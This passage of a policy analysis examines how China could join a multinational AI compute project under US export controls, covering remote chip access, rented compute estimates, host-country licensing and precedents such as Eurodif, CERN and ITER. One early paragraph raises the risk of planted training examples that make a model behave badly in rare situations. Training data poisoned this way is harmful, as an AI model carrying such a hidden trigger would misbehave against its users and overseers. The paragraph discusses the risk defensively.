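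The 950PR would be best suited to answering users' questions, but Ascends in China would need their own copy of the project's weights to do this. They would also need a copy to run the model during evaluation, when the project tests it for dangerous abilities or mistakes. The project could avoid sending the weights for evaluation by having the model answer the test questions abroad and sending only the answers to China, where a Chinese model could grade them. Grading takes less computing than training, so it would use only a small part of a large contribution of Ascends.

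China could instead use its own chips to generate training data. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, such as practice problems with worked solutions. China could produce this text with a public Chinese model like V4 and send it to the cluster abroad, without needing the project's weights or any controlled accelerators. A billion English words take up only about 6 gigabytes. The guidance doesn't address text generated on an Ascend, but receiving it is probably safer for American members than running jobs on the chip.

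But the other members would have to trust the data. Someone in China could plant examples that made the model behave badly in rare situations, and reviewers couldn't read a billion words to find them. The members could test samples and keep the Chinese data out of the most sensitive parts of training, but that would again reduce the contribution's value.

### Which contribution suits which design?

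China would most naturally contribute to a user-access design by paying a fee. A fee also suits the output-only design, where generated data could replace part of the payment. None of the four designs requires China to own shares. It would need them mainly for something like the merger that Goldstein and Salib propose, and the American partner would need Treasury's permission.

A treaty body could make the best use of Chinese staff. It could employ them directly, charge China a fee and give China a vote. This is the most promising combination for a project that wants substantive Chinese participation, but it depends on BIS accepting that the staff really work for the treaty body.

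Chinese chips fit only the split-hardware design, and work best there if they stay in China and do jobs that don't need the project's weights. Contributing them would not itself give China more computing power, because it would already own the chips. China would be giving up some of its scarce supply in return for benefits such as computing time on the H100s or a share of the finished model, both of which would probably need a US licence.

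## Does remote use defeat the purpose of denying chips?

Each of the four designs would keep the controlled accelerators out of China but give China some of what they produce. American officials could object that this gives China exactly what the controls exist to deny. The strength of the objection depends on which aim of the controls they have in mind.

### What are the controls for?

One aim of denying chips is to keep computing power from the Chinese military. BIS described its 2022 and 2023 rules as limiting China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that the rules cover the whole country because controls aimed only at the military wouldn't work under China's policy of military-civil fusion.

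Another aim is to limit how much computing power China can use to train frontier models for any purpose. The same CSIS analysis describes the first controls as an attempt to "strangle" China's AI and supercomputing industries by cutting off high-end chips.

The United States also wants to stay ahead in AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that analysts pay too much attention to semiconductors when the real contest is over advanced AI systems. On this view, the United States loses something whenever China gets a better model, no matter where the chips are.

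Finally, the controls stop China from building up a stock of chips. A country that owns chips can keep using them after relations break down, and its engineers can take them apart.

These aims sometimes call for opposite policies. In January 2026 the US government reopened H200 sales to China while Congress was moving to restrict remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) criticizes the combination for sending mixed signals about what Washington wanted. A Chinese company that buys H200s keeps the chips, while one that rents newer Blackwell chips gets more computing power but no hardware. A government that cared only about China's stock of chips would allow the rentals and block the sales.

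### Who thinks renting defeats the controls?

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act argue that a company no longer needs to possess advanced chips to benefit from them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, made this case in a February letter to Senate leaders, written with Chris McGuire and the heads of two other groups. Their main example was Tencent, which reportedly gained access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider, although it could not lawfully buy them. IAPS also argues that a customer BIS would not allow to buy chips can get the same performance by renting them.

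BIS now accepts that remote use can undermine chip restrictions. When it announced the November 2026 rule, it promised that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third ...", as quoted by National Law Review.

The best argument on the other side comes from people who prefer selling cloud services to selling chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the US government to promote American-run cloud services in countries that are not close allies. The operator can identify its customers, keep records of what they use and cut them off, whereas a seller loses track of a chip once it has crossed the border. But IFP's proposal is for countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, and IFP claims as one benefit that fewer chips would leak to China. It doesn't propose renting to Chinese customers. Egan and Heim came closer to that in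 2023, when they opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers for much the same reasons.

Other opponents of the bill worry about its wider effects. The Carnegie Endowment reports that industry groups and foreign governments are wary of giving the US government such broad power over an international service. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* accepts that the bill would probably hold back foreign adversaries, but expects it to slow US innovation too.

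Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides compare renting with different things. Supporters of the bill compare it with no access, so it looks like a large concession, while IFP compares it with owning the chips, so it looks cautious. Critics and defenders of a joint project would probably make the same two comparisons.

### How much computing power does China rent abroad?

The newsletter ChinaTalk has the newest estimate. Its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in late November, estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the rented share is a third, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. In April, ChinaTalk had estimated that more than a third of all China's computing power was rented. Its analysts have since built a new model and describe the numbers as illustrative.

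King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is roughly everything that cloud companies worldwide could have had available to rent, and King thinks the lower one is much closer to the truth. As far as King knows, providers that track their Chinese customers' use don't share the figure publicly or with the US government. So access is visible to each operator, as defenders of renting say, but it has not been visible to Washington.

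Counting the chips inside China is no easier. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around 2 million. ChinaTalk's figures imply roughly 6 million a year later, including rented chips. Both totals are far above the 231,000 in Abecassis and colleagues' chart for October 2025, which probably missed most of China's chips.

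Most of the known rented capacity is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam that probably serve Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, according to ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data.

Two sites show why Chinese companies want to rent. The one in China uses more than twice as much electricity and cost more than twice as much to provide slightly less computing power. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) estimates that the American company Oracle's data centre in Batam has the equivalent of 84,000 H100s, uses 72 megawatts and cost $2.7 billion. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend chips, at 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts and $6.4 billion.

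Neither is big by American standards. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. That makes Colossus 2 about as large as all the capacity ChinaTalk estimates China rents.

Some of the rented chips probably do ordinary commercial work. The Star's *How Malaysia's data centres became the engine powering China's AI ambitions* (2025) notes that many Chinese companies use offshore facilities to store data from their overseas shopping and video customers. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform. According to ChinaTalk, this is probably TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which needs a lot of computing power to choose which videos to show.

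### The INF Tech contract

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of one such rental, by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Aivres, a US company that builds Nvidia servers, sold 32 GB200 racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. Each rack has 72 Blackwell chips, making 2,304 in all. Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer for Indosat, which bought the racks only after INF Tech had signed. The racks were in place in Jakarta by October 2025.

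Lawyers told the Journal that the deal was legal, since nobody involved was on the US export blacklist and no chip went to China. Under the November 2026 rule, Aivres would need a licence to ship the racks, because their combined TPP of about 83 million is nearly seven times the threshold.

Indosat bought the chips because a Chinese customer had already agreed to rent them, which also weakens any defence that they were available to everyone. A joint project would be in the same position, since it would order its cluster knowing which members would use it.

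### What could Chinese users train?

Dividing the 12 million threshold by 16 gives 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 40% of that speed, a 90-day run (about 7.8 million seconds) would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is a little more than half of what DeepSeek-R1 took and less than 1/200 of what Grok 4 took. Grok 4 is the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI, though newer models whose developers haven't published figures may have taken more. Two models from 2024, Yi Lightning and Meta's Llama 3 70B, each took just under 10^25 operations, also according to Epoch AI, so matching either would take about a year.

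The table applies the same assumptions to larger groups of chips. The last row is hypothetical, because no single run could use chips spread over so many sites.

| Computing power | Operations in 90 days | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 757 H100s, just under the threshold | 2.3 × 10^24 | 53 years |
| The Beijing institute's 1,000 H100s | 3.1 × 10^24 | 40 years |
| INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips | 1.6 × 10^25 | 7.6 years |
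| The whole example cluster of 10,000 H100s | 3.1 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| Oracle's Batam site | 2.6 × 10^26 | 6 months |
| Everything ChinaTalk thinks China rents | 3.7 × 10^27 | 12 days |

Remote access can defeat the aim of limiting China's frontier training, and at the largest rented sites it probably has. The computing power available for training does not depend on where the chips are. Remote users are limited by the number of chips they can use, and the United States can set that number as low as it likes through a quota or a licence condition.

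Jacobs writes in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that the Financial Times found parts of the training of Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao models took place in Southeast Asia, which supports Carnegie's account. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, examined six leading models from four Chinese laboratories and thinks they show signs of Blackwell chips, which those laboratories could only have rented or smuggled.

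The most detailed case is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, citing The Information, reports that Moonshot trained the 2.8-trillion-weight model partly on Nvidia Blackwell chips. No single supplier had enough, so the company combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers and adjusted the networking between separate data centres. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had also used Blackwell servers in Thailand. Moonshot didn't comment at the time.

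Renting does have drawbacks for training. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* points out that customers often share capacity and depend on the operator's timetable. Epoch AI analysed the spending of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that developers need chips for experiments as well as for the final run. A laboratory limited to 757 H100s abroad would get the most out of them by running its experiments on chips in China.

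The threshold will also allow stronger models each year if training methods keep improving. At the estimated threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues cited, 2.3 × 10^24 operations in late 2028 could train a model that takes about 2 × 10^25 now. But Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A Chinese user who stayed under the limit would therefore fall further behind the frontier, though it would eventually train models as strong as today's. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether Washington fears China reaching a particular level of ability or narrowing the gap with the frontier.

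### Does renting help the Chinese military?

Remote access seems a poor way for the Chinese armed forces to get computing power for their own use, so in this respect it is safer for the United States than putting the chips in China. The armed forces would have to run sensitive work on foreign machines that the operator can switch off and that US intelligence might be watching. Carnegie guesses that Chinese companies avoid American data centres for fear of surveillance, and the armed forces should have even more reason to do so.

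The People's Liberation Army is more likely to benefit through civilian companies that train models abroad and bring them home. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that reviewed thousands of the army's AI-related contracts. Close to three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. A data centre that turned away only traditional arms makers would miss most of the army's suppliers.

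INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military applications, and there is no public evidence that it does. But its founder heads Fudan University's AI institute, and the university had representatives at the negotiations with Indosat. An American official would have had no easy way to find out where their ideas or models went afterwards. Neither supporters of the controls nor INF Tech can prove whether the deal helped the army.

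The letter's other main example is DeepSeek, and it quotes a US official who accused the company of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. According to Jacobs, however, DeepSeek is the exception among leading Chinese laboratories because it trains its models in China, on Nvidia chips that it acquired before the latest bans. Restricting remote access would not have stopped it, since its chips were already in China, where the United States could no longer reach them.

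### How much of the US lead is at stake?

ChinaTalk estimates how much ending the rentals would delay China in reaching a given amount of frontier computing power, counting clusters of more than 2,000 chips. For every 10 percentage points of China's rented computing that the November rule stops, the delay at the end of 2028 grows by a bit more than a month. At that rate, the six-month delay in the article's title would require stopping a little over half of the rented computing.

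Whether the rule can do this depends on enforcement. The exemption for recommender systems could cover much of what ByteDance rents in Johor if BIS reads it broadly, and McGuire called it potentially "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". ChinaTalk also expects Chinese companies to keep getting some capacity through intermediaries.

The same rate gives a rough estimate of how much time the United States would lose through a joint project. The institute's 1,000 H100s are less than a thousandth of what China already rents, so they would hardly change the result. A tenth of a million-chip project would be 100,000 H100s, or about 8% of the rented total, and the United States would lose about a month. The loss would probably be smaller by 2028, because without the rule China would be renting more by then.

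ChinaTalk argues, though, that the gap between the two countries' models is narrower than the gap in their computing power, because the country that is behind can copy what worked, learn from the leader's outputs or steal weights. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission, Lohn (2026) estimates that Chinese models are about half a year behind the American leaders. If so, giving China the weights of a truly frontier model could shrink the American lead several times as much as giving it a tenth of the chips.

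### Chips that China could keep or study

Remote access does best on this aim, because the customer has no hardware when a rental ends. DeepSeek could continue full-scale training inside China after the United States tightened its bans, which a company that depended on rented chips could not have done. In early November, after US officials raised concerns, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent. Cloud companies also charge more to cover the risk of a ban. One proposal would have had Moonshot pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer for Blackwells in Europe, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026), which cites CNBC.

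BIS appears to treat renting chips differently from owning them. A House committee disclosed in November that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned every application without acting on it. Approval would have added about as much Chinese-owned computing power as China rents in total.

Preventing China from studying the chips is a weaker reason for denying them. Chinese engineers need only a few samples to examine a design, and smugglers have already supplied far more than that. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips, which sells for about $600,000 elsewhere, recently fetched $2.8 million in China. The newest chips are evidently reaching China, but the price suggests they are scarce, so the controls seem to work by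 limiting the number of chips rather than by keeping their designs secret.

The benefit also disappears if the chips don't stay outside China. In 2026, at the FBI's request, Indonesian police searched a site linked to Megaspeed and found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked and had no GPUs. An Indonesian official alleged that much of the hardware had gone on to China, possibly by private jet, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). Megaspeed has denied illegally diverting chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. Chips would be much harder to steal from a joint project with staff from several governments on site.

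### What changes when the members train one model?

A joint project would mostly use its chips to train a model that belongs to all the members, whereas a customer who rents chips takes home the model it trains. What China gains would therefore depend less on its quota of chips than on who receives the weights and the training methods.

Limiting China's computing time does almost nothing to limit what it gets from a shared model. If all 10,000 H100s in the example cluster train one model for 90 days, the run takes about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. China pays for a tenth of the chips but gets the full model if every member receives the weights. With only its own tenth, it could have used just 3.1 × 10^24 operations for training. Cutting China's quota to a twentieth would halve its bill, but it would still receive the same model.

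With the equivalent of 1.2 million rented H100s, Chinese companies could train a much larger model than the project's by themselves, or at least they could until November. Sharing the weights would be a serious concession only if the project's model were better than the best Chinese models, which would require a far larger cluster or better methods.

Even then, as Goldstein and Salib point out, a model is of little use without the chips to run it. King calculates that China will own less than 5% as much computing power as America in 2026. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within 48 hours of launching Kimi K3 because its chips couldn't keep up with demand. China would face the same shortage when running a copy of a joint model, unless the agreement also gave it computing time. Negotiators could grant either the weights or the computing time for inference without the other.

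Remote use looks much more compatible with the controls if the weights stay abroad and China gets only answers, although some ability would still leak because the answers can be used to train other models. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot did this on a large scale without any joint project, training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's models.

Methods may be China's largest gain from remote access. Lohn lists them separately from weights and chips, as "algorithms or tacit knowledge for training". Their value to China depends on how many chips it has at home. On ChinaTalk's estimate, those chips provide four-fifths of China's computing power, so a method new to Chinese laboratories that got 25% more work out of them would add as much as all the computing power China rents. If only clusters suited to frontier training are counted, the required gain rises to 50%. If training methods become three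 times as efficient each year, these gains correspond to about two and a half and four and a half months of progress. An American negotiator who fought hard over the quota but let Chinese staff watch the whole training run would have protected computing time, the less valuable of the two.

### Would a project free China's own chips?

China could benefit even if it never received the weights. Every job Chinese researchers run on the project's H100s is one they don't have to run at home, which frees chips in China for other work, including work the project would never approve. Quotas and download limits would not prevent this displacement.

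China is short of chips, so any that a joint project freed would have other users waiting. According to figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Chinese supply in 2026 will be at most 3.5 million chips, including about a million made overseas, while demand will be far above 5 million. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, forecasts that the shortage will get worse as models grow. Moonshot's search for capacity in Europe fits this pattern. Two of CNBC's sources said the company mainly wanted those chips to run Kimi for users, which it reportedly does largely on Nvidia's weaker H20s.

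The size of the effect depends on what the Chinese researchers would otherwise have done. If the institute would have trained the same model in China, its 1,000 H100s free about 1,300 Ascend 910Cs, judging by TPP. The true number would be higher, because training on Chinese chips costs more. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented. If the institute would not have trained the model at all, the project frees no Chinese chips. Most cases would fall in between. A government with too few chips has probably already put its most important work first, so the freed chips would tend to go to less urgent jobs, and military jobs would have had their chips anyway.

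The members could ask China to offset the gain. Under the split-hardware design, China might commit 1,300 Ascends to the project's work for as long as the institute has its 1,000 H100s. The other members would need to send inspectors into a Chinese data centre to measure whether the Ascends were doing that work. China might well refuse, or ask to inspect an American data centre in return.

An offset would not be worth the trouble for the example cluster. Remote access would free only 1,300 chips, less than a thousandth of the 1.6 million AI chips Huawei expects to make in 2026. Access to a tenth of a million-chip project would free about 130,000, or 8% of that output, which is enough for the other members to insist on an offset.

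## Which countries could host the computers, and could China rely on access there?

A host country would need plenty of electricity, US permission to receive the chips, and a government that both Washington and Beijing could work with. The November 2026 rule made US permission depend more on where the data centre is.

### Where can the chips go?

Before November, sellers needed US licences to send the most advanced accelerators to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the list because BIS thinks chips sent there are too likely to end up in China or other restricted places. The licence requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even if no Chinese company will use the chips. Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if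 the exporter files monthly reports, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

| Host | Licence needed because of the location? | Exemptions and review |
|---|---|---|
| Countries on none of the lists, such as Germany, Japan and Switzerland | No | None needed |
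| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Yes | US-headquartered recipients are exempt |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | The government and listed companies are exempt; BIS presumes approval for others |
| Other countries that already needed licences, such as Saudi Arabia | Yes | BIS presumes approval, but mostly presumes denial for countries under a US arms embargo |

A&O Shearman lists no presumption of approval for the five new countries, so an applicant there can't count on one.

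The location adds little difficulty for a large project, since the supplier would need a licence under § 744.24 in any country, but it matters more for a small one. A pilot project might have 2,000 H100s and give Chinese users access to 700 of them, which is below the 12 million TPP threshold. The supplier could deliver all 2,000 to Germany without a licence. In Malaysia, it would need a licence for every chip, including the 1,300 that Chinese users could not access, unless an American company received them.

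The five countries include Malaysia and Indonesia, where operators have the most experience serving Chinese customers with advanced chips. A pilot there would now be simplest with an American operator. But Trump said in November that he wouldn't let US companies build data centres abroad, and if he follows through, the exemption may be of little use for new sites.

The rule also puts host governments at risk of US penalties. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will look for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations. A country like Malaysia, which sells a lot of electronics to the United States, could lose far more from import restrictions than one data centre would earn. Its government would probably want Washington's written approval before letting any Chinese members log in, even for a pilot that needed no licence.

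### Pressure to choose a side

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter telling dozens of countries to choose between American and Chinese AI groupings. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, summarises the report. The American grouping is Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals that nearly two dozen countries have joined. The Chinese grouping is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries agreed to found in Shanghai in July 2026 to promote cooperation on AI and its governance.

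The draft letter was addressed to the 35 countries that had signed a US "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. It warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. It didn't name China, but a US official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". Reuters couldn't determine when Washington meant to send the letter or whether the text might change before then.

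Washington could hardly use this letter to punish a country for hosting a joint project that the United States had itself joined, but the pressure would still narrow the choice of host. A country that joined WAICO might lose American goodwill and an easy supply of chips, while one that stayed out at Washington's request would look less neutral to Beijing. If the letter went out and most countries complied, few would be left that had good relations with both sides and could also import the chips.

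Joining the American side doesn't guarantee easy access to chips either. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists Singapore among the Pax Silica signatories, yet BIS named it one of five countries with a high risk of diversion.

### What the UAE accepted

The United Arab Emirates has probably gone further than any other country in accepting American conditions in return for chips. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion partnership with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. The American and Emirati governments helped shape the agreement behind it, which set binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. The UAE also committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), had to remove Huawei equipment.

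The Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and the Saudi company Humain could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. By TPP, that many GB300s equal about 119,000 H100s, or 12 times the example cluster. The UAE's ambassador confirmed the first delivery of advanced chips in May 2026, two years after the Microsoft deal. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that at a meeting in March, US officials promised the UAE continued access to American chips, but only "with demonstrable security compliance".

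In July BIS let the UAE government, G42 and G42's affiliate Core42 receive advanced chips without a licence, along with eight American companies that include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), requires G42 and Core42 to become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep this status. So one of America's most favoured partners got less than nine months of certainty about chip access for its leading AI company.

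G42 is also piloting a "common operating picture", a system that would let American partners see in real time who is using its chips. The embassy says it uses cryptography to track every token and workload, to show that nobody who would violate US or UAE law has access. A US official called the arrangement voluntary.

A joint project could use such a system to enforce its quotas and show Washington that Chinese members were keeping to them. But China would be accepting live American monitoring of its researchers' work, which goes well beyond the customer checks BIS already expects. The members could limit the feed to identities and chip-hours, or send it to an auditor.

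The UAE's special status wouldn't exempt a project from the rules on Chinese users. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that chips sent to the UAE for companies headquartered in China still need a licence. Beijing might not regard the UAE as neutral either. The Emirati ambassador says the country is "all in on American tech" and "not hedging".

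### Who can switch off a foreign data centre?

A country may not control the data centres on its territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value, which the study uses as a stand-in for computing capacity. This is an initial estimate based on public information. If it is roughly right, the US government could reach about half of the foreign capacity by giving orders to American companies, without asking the host government.

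A local operator would be harder for the US government to command, but it would still depend on American chips. BIS can't physically shut down servers in an existing Johor data centre, so it threatens to withhold later deliveries if the operator keeps serving Chinese customers without a licence. A Malaysian company willing to forgo new American chips could keep serving Chinese users until its machines wore out, though it would also risk penalties.

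Who operates the computers may therefore matter more to China than which country hosts them. An American company would probably obey an order to cut off Chinese users within days, as Anthropic did when it shut off its models after the commerce secretary's letter. A Malaysian or Swiss company could at least take time to negotiate. US officials would prefer an American company for the same reason, and in the five listed countries the licence exemption also favours an American operator.

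A joint project would probably need a US licence for its Chinese users wherever its computers were, and that licence would be easy to withdraw. The EAR let BIS revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice. Licences normally last four years, so one issued in 2027 would normally run into the next president's term. Congress could also end the access by statute, and the defence bill may do so before any project begins.

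US policy has also changed too often to plan around. BIS has made seven major changes in just over four years, including the first controls in October 2022, and some went in opposite directions. A joint project would take longer than that to negotiate, build and use.

The host or operator could also end access for its own reasons. A new government might dislike the electricity use, want better terms or give in to American pressure. Commercial operators have already been cautious. Oracle, for example, cancelled its lease to Tencent before the November rule existed.

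### How do Chinese officials and scholars see dependence?

China's official position is that it shouldn't depend on foreign technology for AI. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China must master core technologies such as high-end chips and build AI hardware and software that it controls itself. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. If the government doesn't want American chips in state-funded data centres in China, where it would physically control them, it seems unlikely to rely on American chips in Malaysia for anything important.

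Chinese companies still rent American chips abroad despite the risk of losing access, and Beijing has evidently tolerated this. Beijing may accept foreign computing as a useful supplement if Chinese chips can do the essential work.

The fullest scholarly account is a March 2026 analysis by Yao Xu and Li Chenyao of Fudan University. They mainly discuss a draft BIS rule that would have tied each licence to the number of chips. Buyers of more than 1,000 GB300s would have needed prior approval, and any group of more than 200,000 would have required security assurances from the host government and investment in American AI. BIS withdrew the draft that month. Yao and Li argue that such rules make the United States the "gatekeeper" of the world's AI infrastructure, because operators lose their chips unless they disclose their customers, which loses them those customers' trust. They say a data centre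 in Europe or Southeast Asia would increasingly become an American "enclave" on the host's soil.

Much of what Yao and Li feared has happened since, although "enclave" is a strong word for a rule that never took effect. The UAE has offered to let Washington monitor its chips in real time. The November rule requires sellers to collect information about the data centre's customers, and an operator that refuses risks losing its supply.

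Yao and Li also see the partial reopening of chip sales to China as a strategy. They think a complete cut-off would push foreign competitors to develop their own chips faster, while limited sales could keep them in a "long-term follower position". Beijing could see remote access to a joint project in much the same way. If Chinese researchers got used to Nvidia's chips and software abroad, Chinese chipmakers would have fewer customers and less feedback, and Washington could still withdraw the access later. Egan and Heim used a similar argument against banning Chinese cloud customers.

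The two scholars were more optimistic about access on one point. They thought the United States could never fully stop remote use of chips abroad, because customers can hide behind virtual private networks and complex routing. That may be true of covert commercial rentals, but an official project would be easy to cut off, since its Chinese users would have registered under their own names. A company that breaks US rules by renting from several small providers through intermediaries may get more dependable access than a government that signs a treaty.

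Commentators in the state press are blunter. Li Yong of the China Society for World Trade Organization Studies told Qi and Yin that Washington wants to cut China off from hardware by drawing a "digital curtain" through the market. Hu Qimu, of a Chinese forum on the digital economy, argued in the same article that the American and Chinese economies complement each other, because American AI needs the industrial uses that Chinese manufacturing offers. Hu's argument leaves more room for a joint project, but it suggests that China should contribute customers and factories, and it doesn't address what happens if relations break down.

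### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Governments have faced this problem before, with nuclear fuel. In the 1970s France led a multinational company, Eurodif, that built a uranium enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. In 1975 Iran took over the 10% interest of Sweden, which had left the group. Iran held the stake by owning 40% of Sofidif, a joint company with France that owned a quarter of Eurodif. Iran also lent $1 billion for the plant's construction and was entitled to a tenth of its output.

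The plant began producing in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. Iran's new government dropped most of the Shah's nuclear programme, stopped its payments and asked for the loan back. When it later wanted its share of the uranium, France refused. After years of negotiation, the two governments settled in 1991, and France repaid more than $1.6 billion in total. Iran kept its shares but got no enriched uranium. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

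This is the closest precedent to the compromise. Iran paid for a tenth of a sensitive plant that it couldn't build itself, the plant stayed in another country, and politics then stopped delivery. Ownership didn't help Iran, which suggests that China would gain little security by buying shares in a joint project instead of paying a fee. Iran got its money back 12 years after the revolution, long after the fuel programme that the investment was meant to serve had changed.

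The comparison is unfair to France in one respect, because Iran cancelled its side of the bargain first. China would be in a much stronger position than Iran was. Iran had no enrichment plant of its own, while ChinaTalk estimates that four-fifths of China's AI computing power is at home. But if France had delivered a few years' worth of enriched uranium before 1979, Iran would have kept it, whereas computing time leaves behind only the results. A Chinese member that was allowed to download those results would be better protected than one that had to leave them abroad.

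### Russia and CERN

CERN's Council, which represents the laboratory's member states, suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. That June it announced that it intended to let its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire, and it confirmed the decision in December 2023. The agreement with Belarus ended in June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access to the laboratory.

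Two details are encouraging for a project with Chinese members. CERN gave Russia 29 months' notice, so Russian institutes had time to finish or hand over their work. It also excluded scientists based on their employer, not their nationality, so Russians who worked for institutes elsewhere could stay. Some who had worked in Russia moved to such institutes. The November 2026 rule makes nearly the same distinction, which is another reason for China to prefer that some of its researchers join a treaty body's own staff.

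CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental organisation based near Moscow to which Russia is the largest contributor. The institute therefore kept a link to CERN that the Russian government had lost. China could perhaps take part through a similar body with several other member countries, though BIS might treat one headquartered in China as a covered company.

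CERN's treatment of Russia is a weaker guide to how quickly China could lose access and what rights it would have. CERN does no secret or military work and publishes its results, so it could wait 29 months for its agreements with Russia to run out. A US president who thought that an AI cluster was helping an enemy would not wait that long. Russia was only an observer at CERN, without a vote, whereas a treaty-body design would make China a member. It is hard to say how much a vote would help, because a majority that wants a member out can usually find a way, and the United States could cut off the supply of chips without winning any vote.

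The reason for the break matters most to Beijing. For China, the obvious equivalent would be a war over Taiwan. Chinese planners would presumably assume that remote access would end on the first day of such a war, and perhaps earlier. Remote access would therefore be useless for anything China needed during a crisis, but it could still be useful for training a medical model in peacetime.

### China's parts for ITER

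ITER has lasted much better. Its seven members signed the agreement in November 2006, and it came into force in October 2007 for 35 years, with a possible extension of up to 10 more. The European Union, as host, pays about 45% of construction costs, while China and the five other members pay about 9% each. China's share is close to the tenth in the Beijing institute example.

Members contribute mostly by making parts of the reactor and shipping them to France. China's parts include superconducting cable, supports for the magnets and equipment for their power supply. In return, every member has access to all of the project's technology and results. After ten years any member except the host may withdraw, but it must still meet its share of the construction costs.

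The arrangement has survived serious strain. The project continued after the US Congress cut almost all of the American contribution for 2008. Russia shipped a large magnet coil to France in late 2022, months after it invaded Ukraine and while CERN was preparing to end its cooperation with Russia. No member has expelled another, and China has kept working with the United States on the project through eight years of trade disputes.

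In-kind contributions probably explain part of this. A reactor with a missing magnet doesn't work, and replacing the supplier would take years, so each member has leverage over the others. China also gets much of its benefit early and at home, because its manufacturers learn to make the parts whether or not the reactor ever runs.

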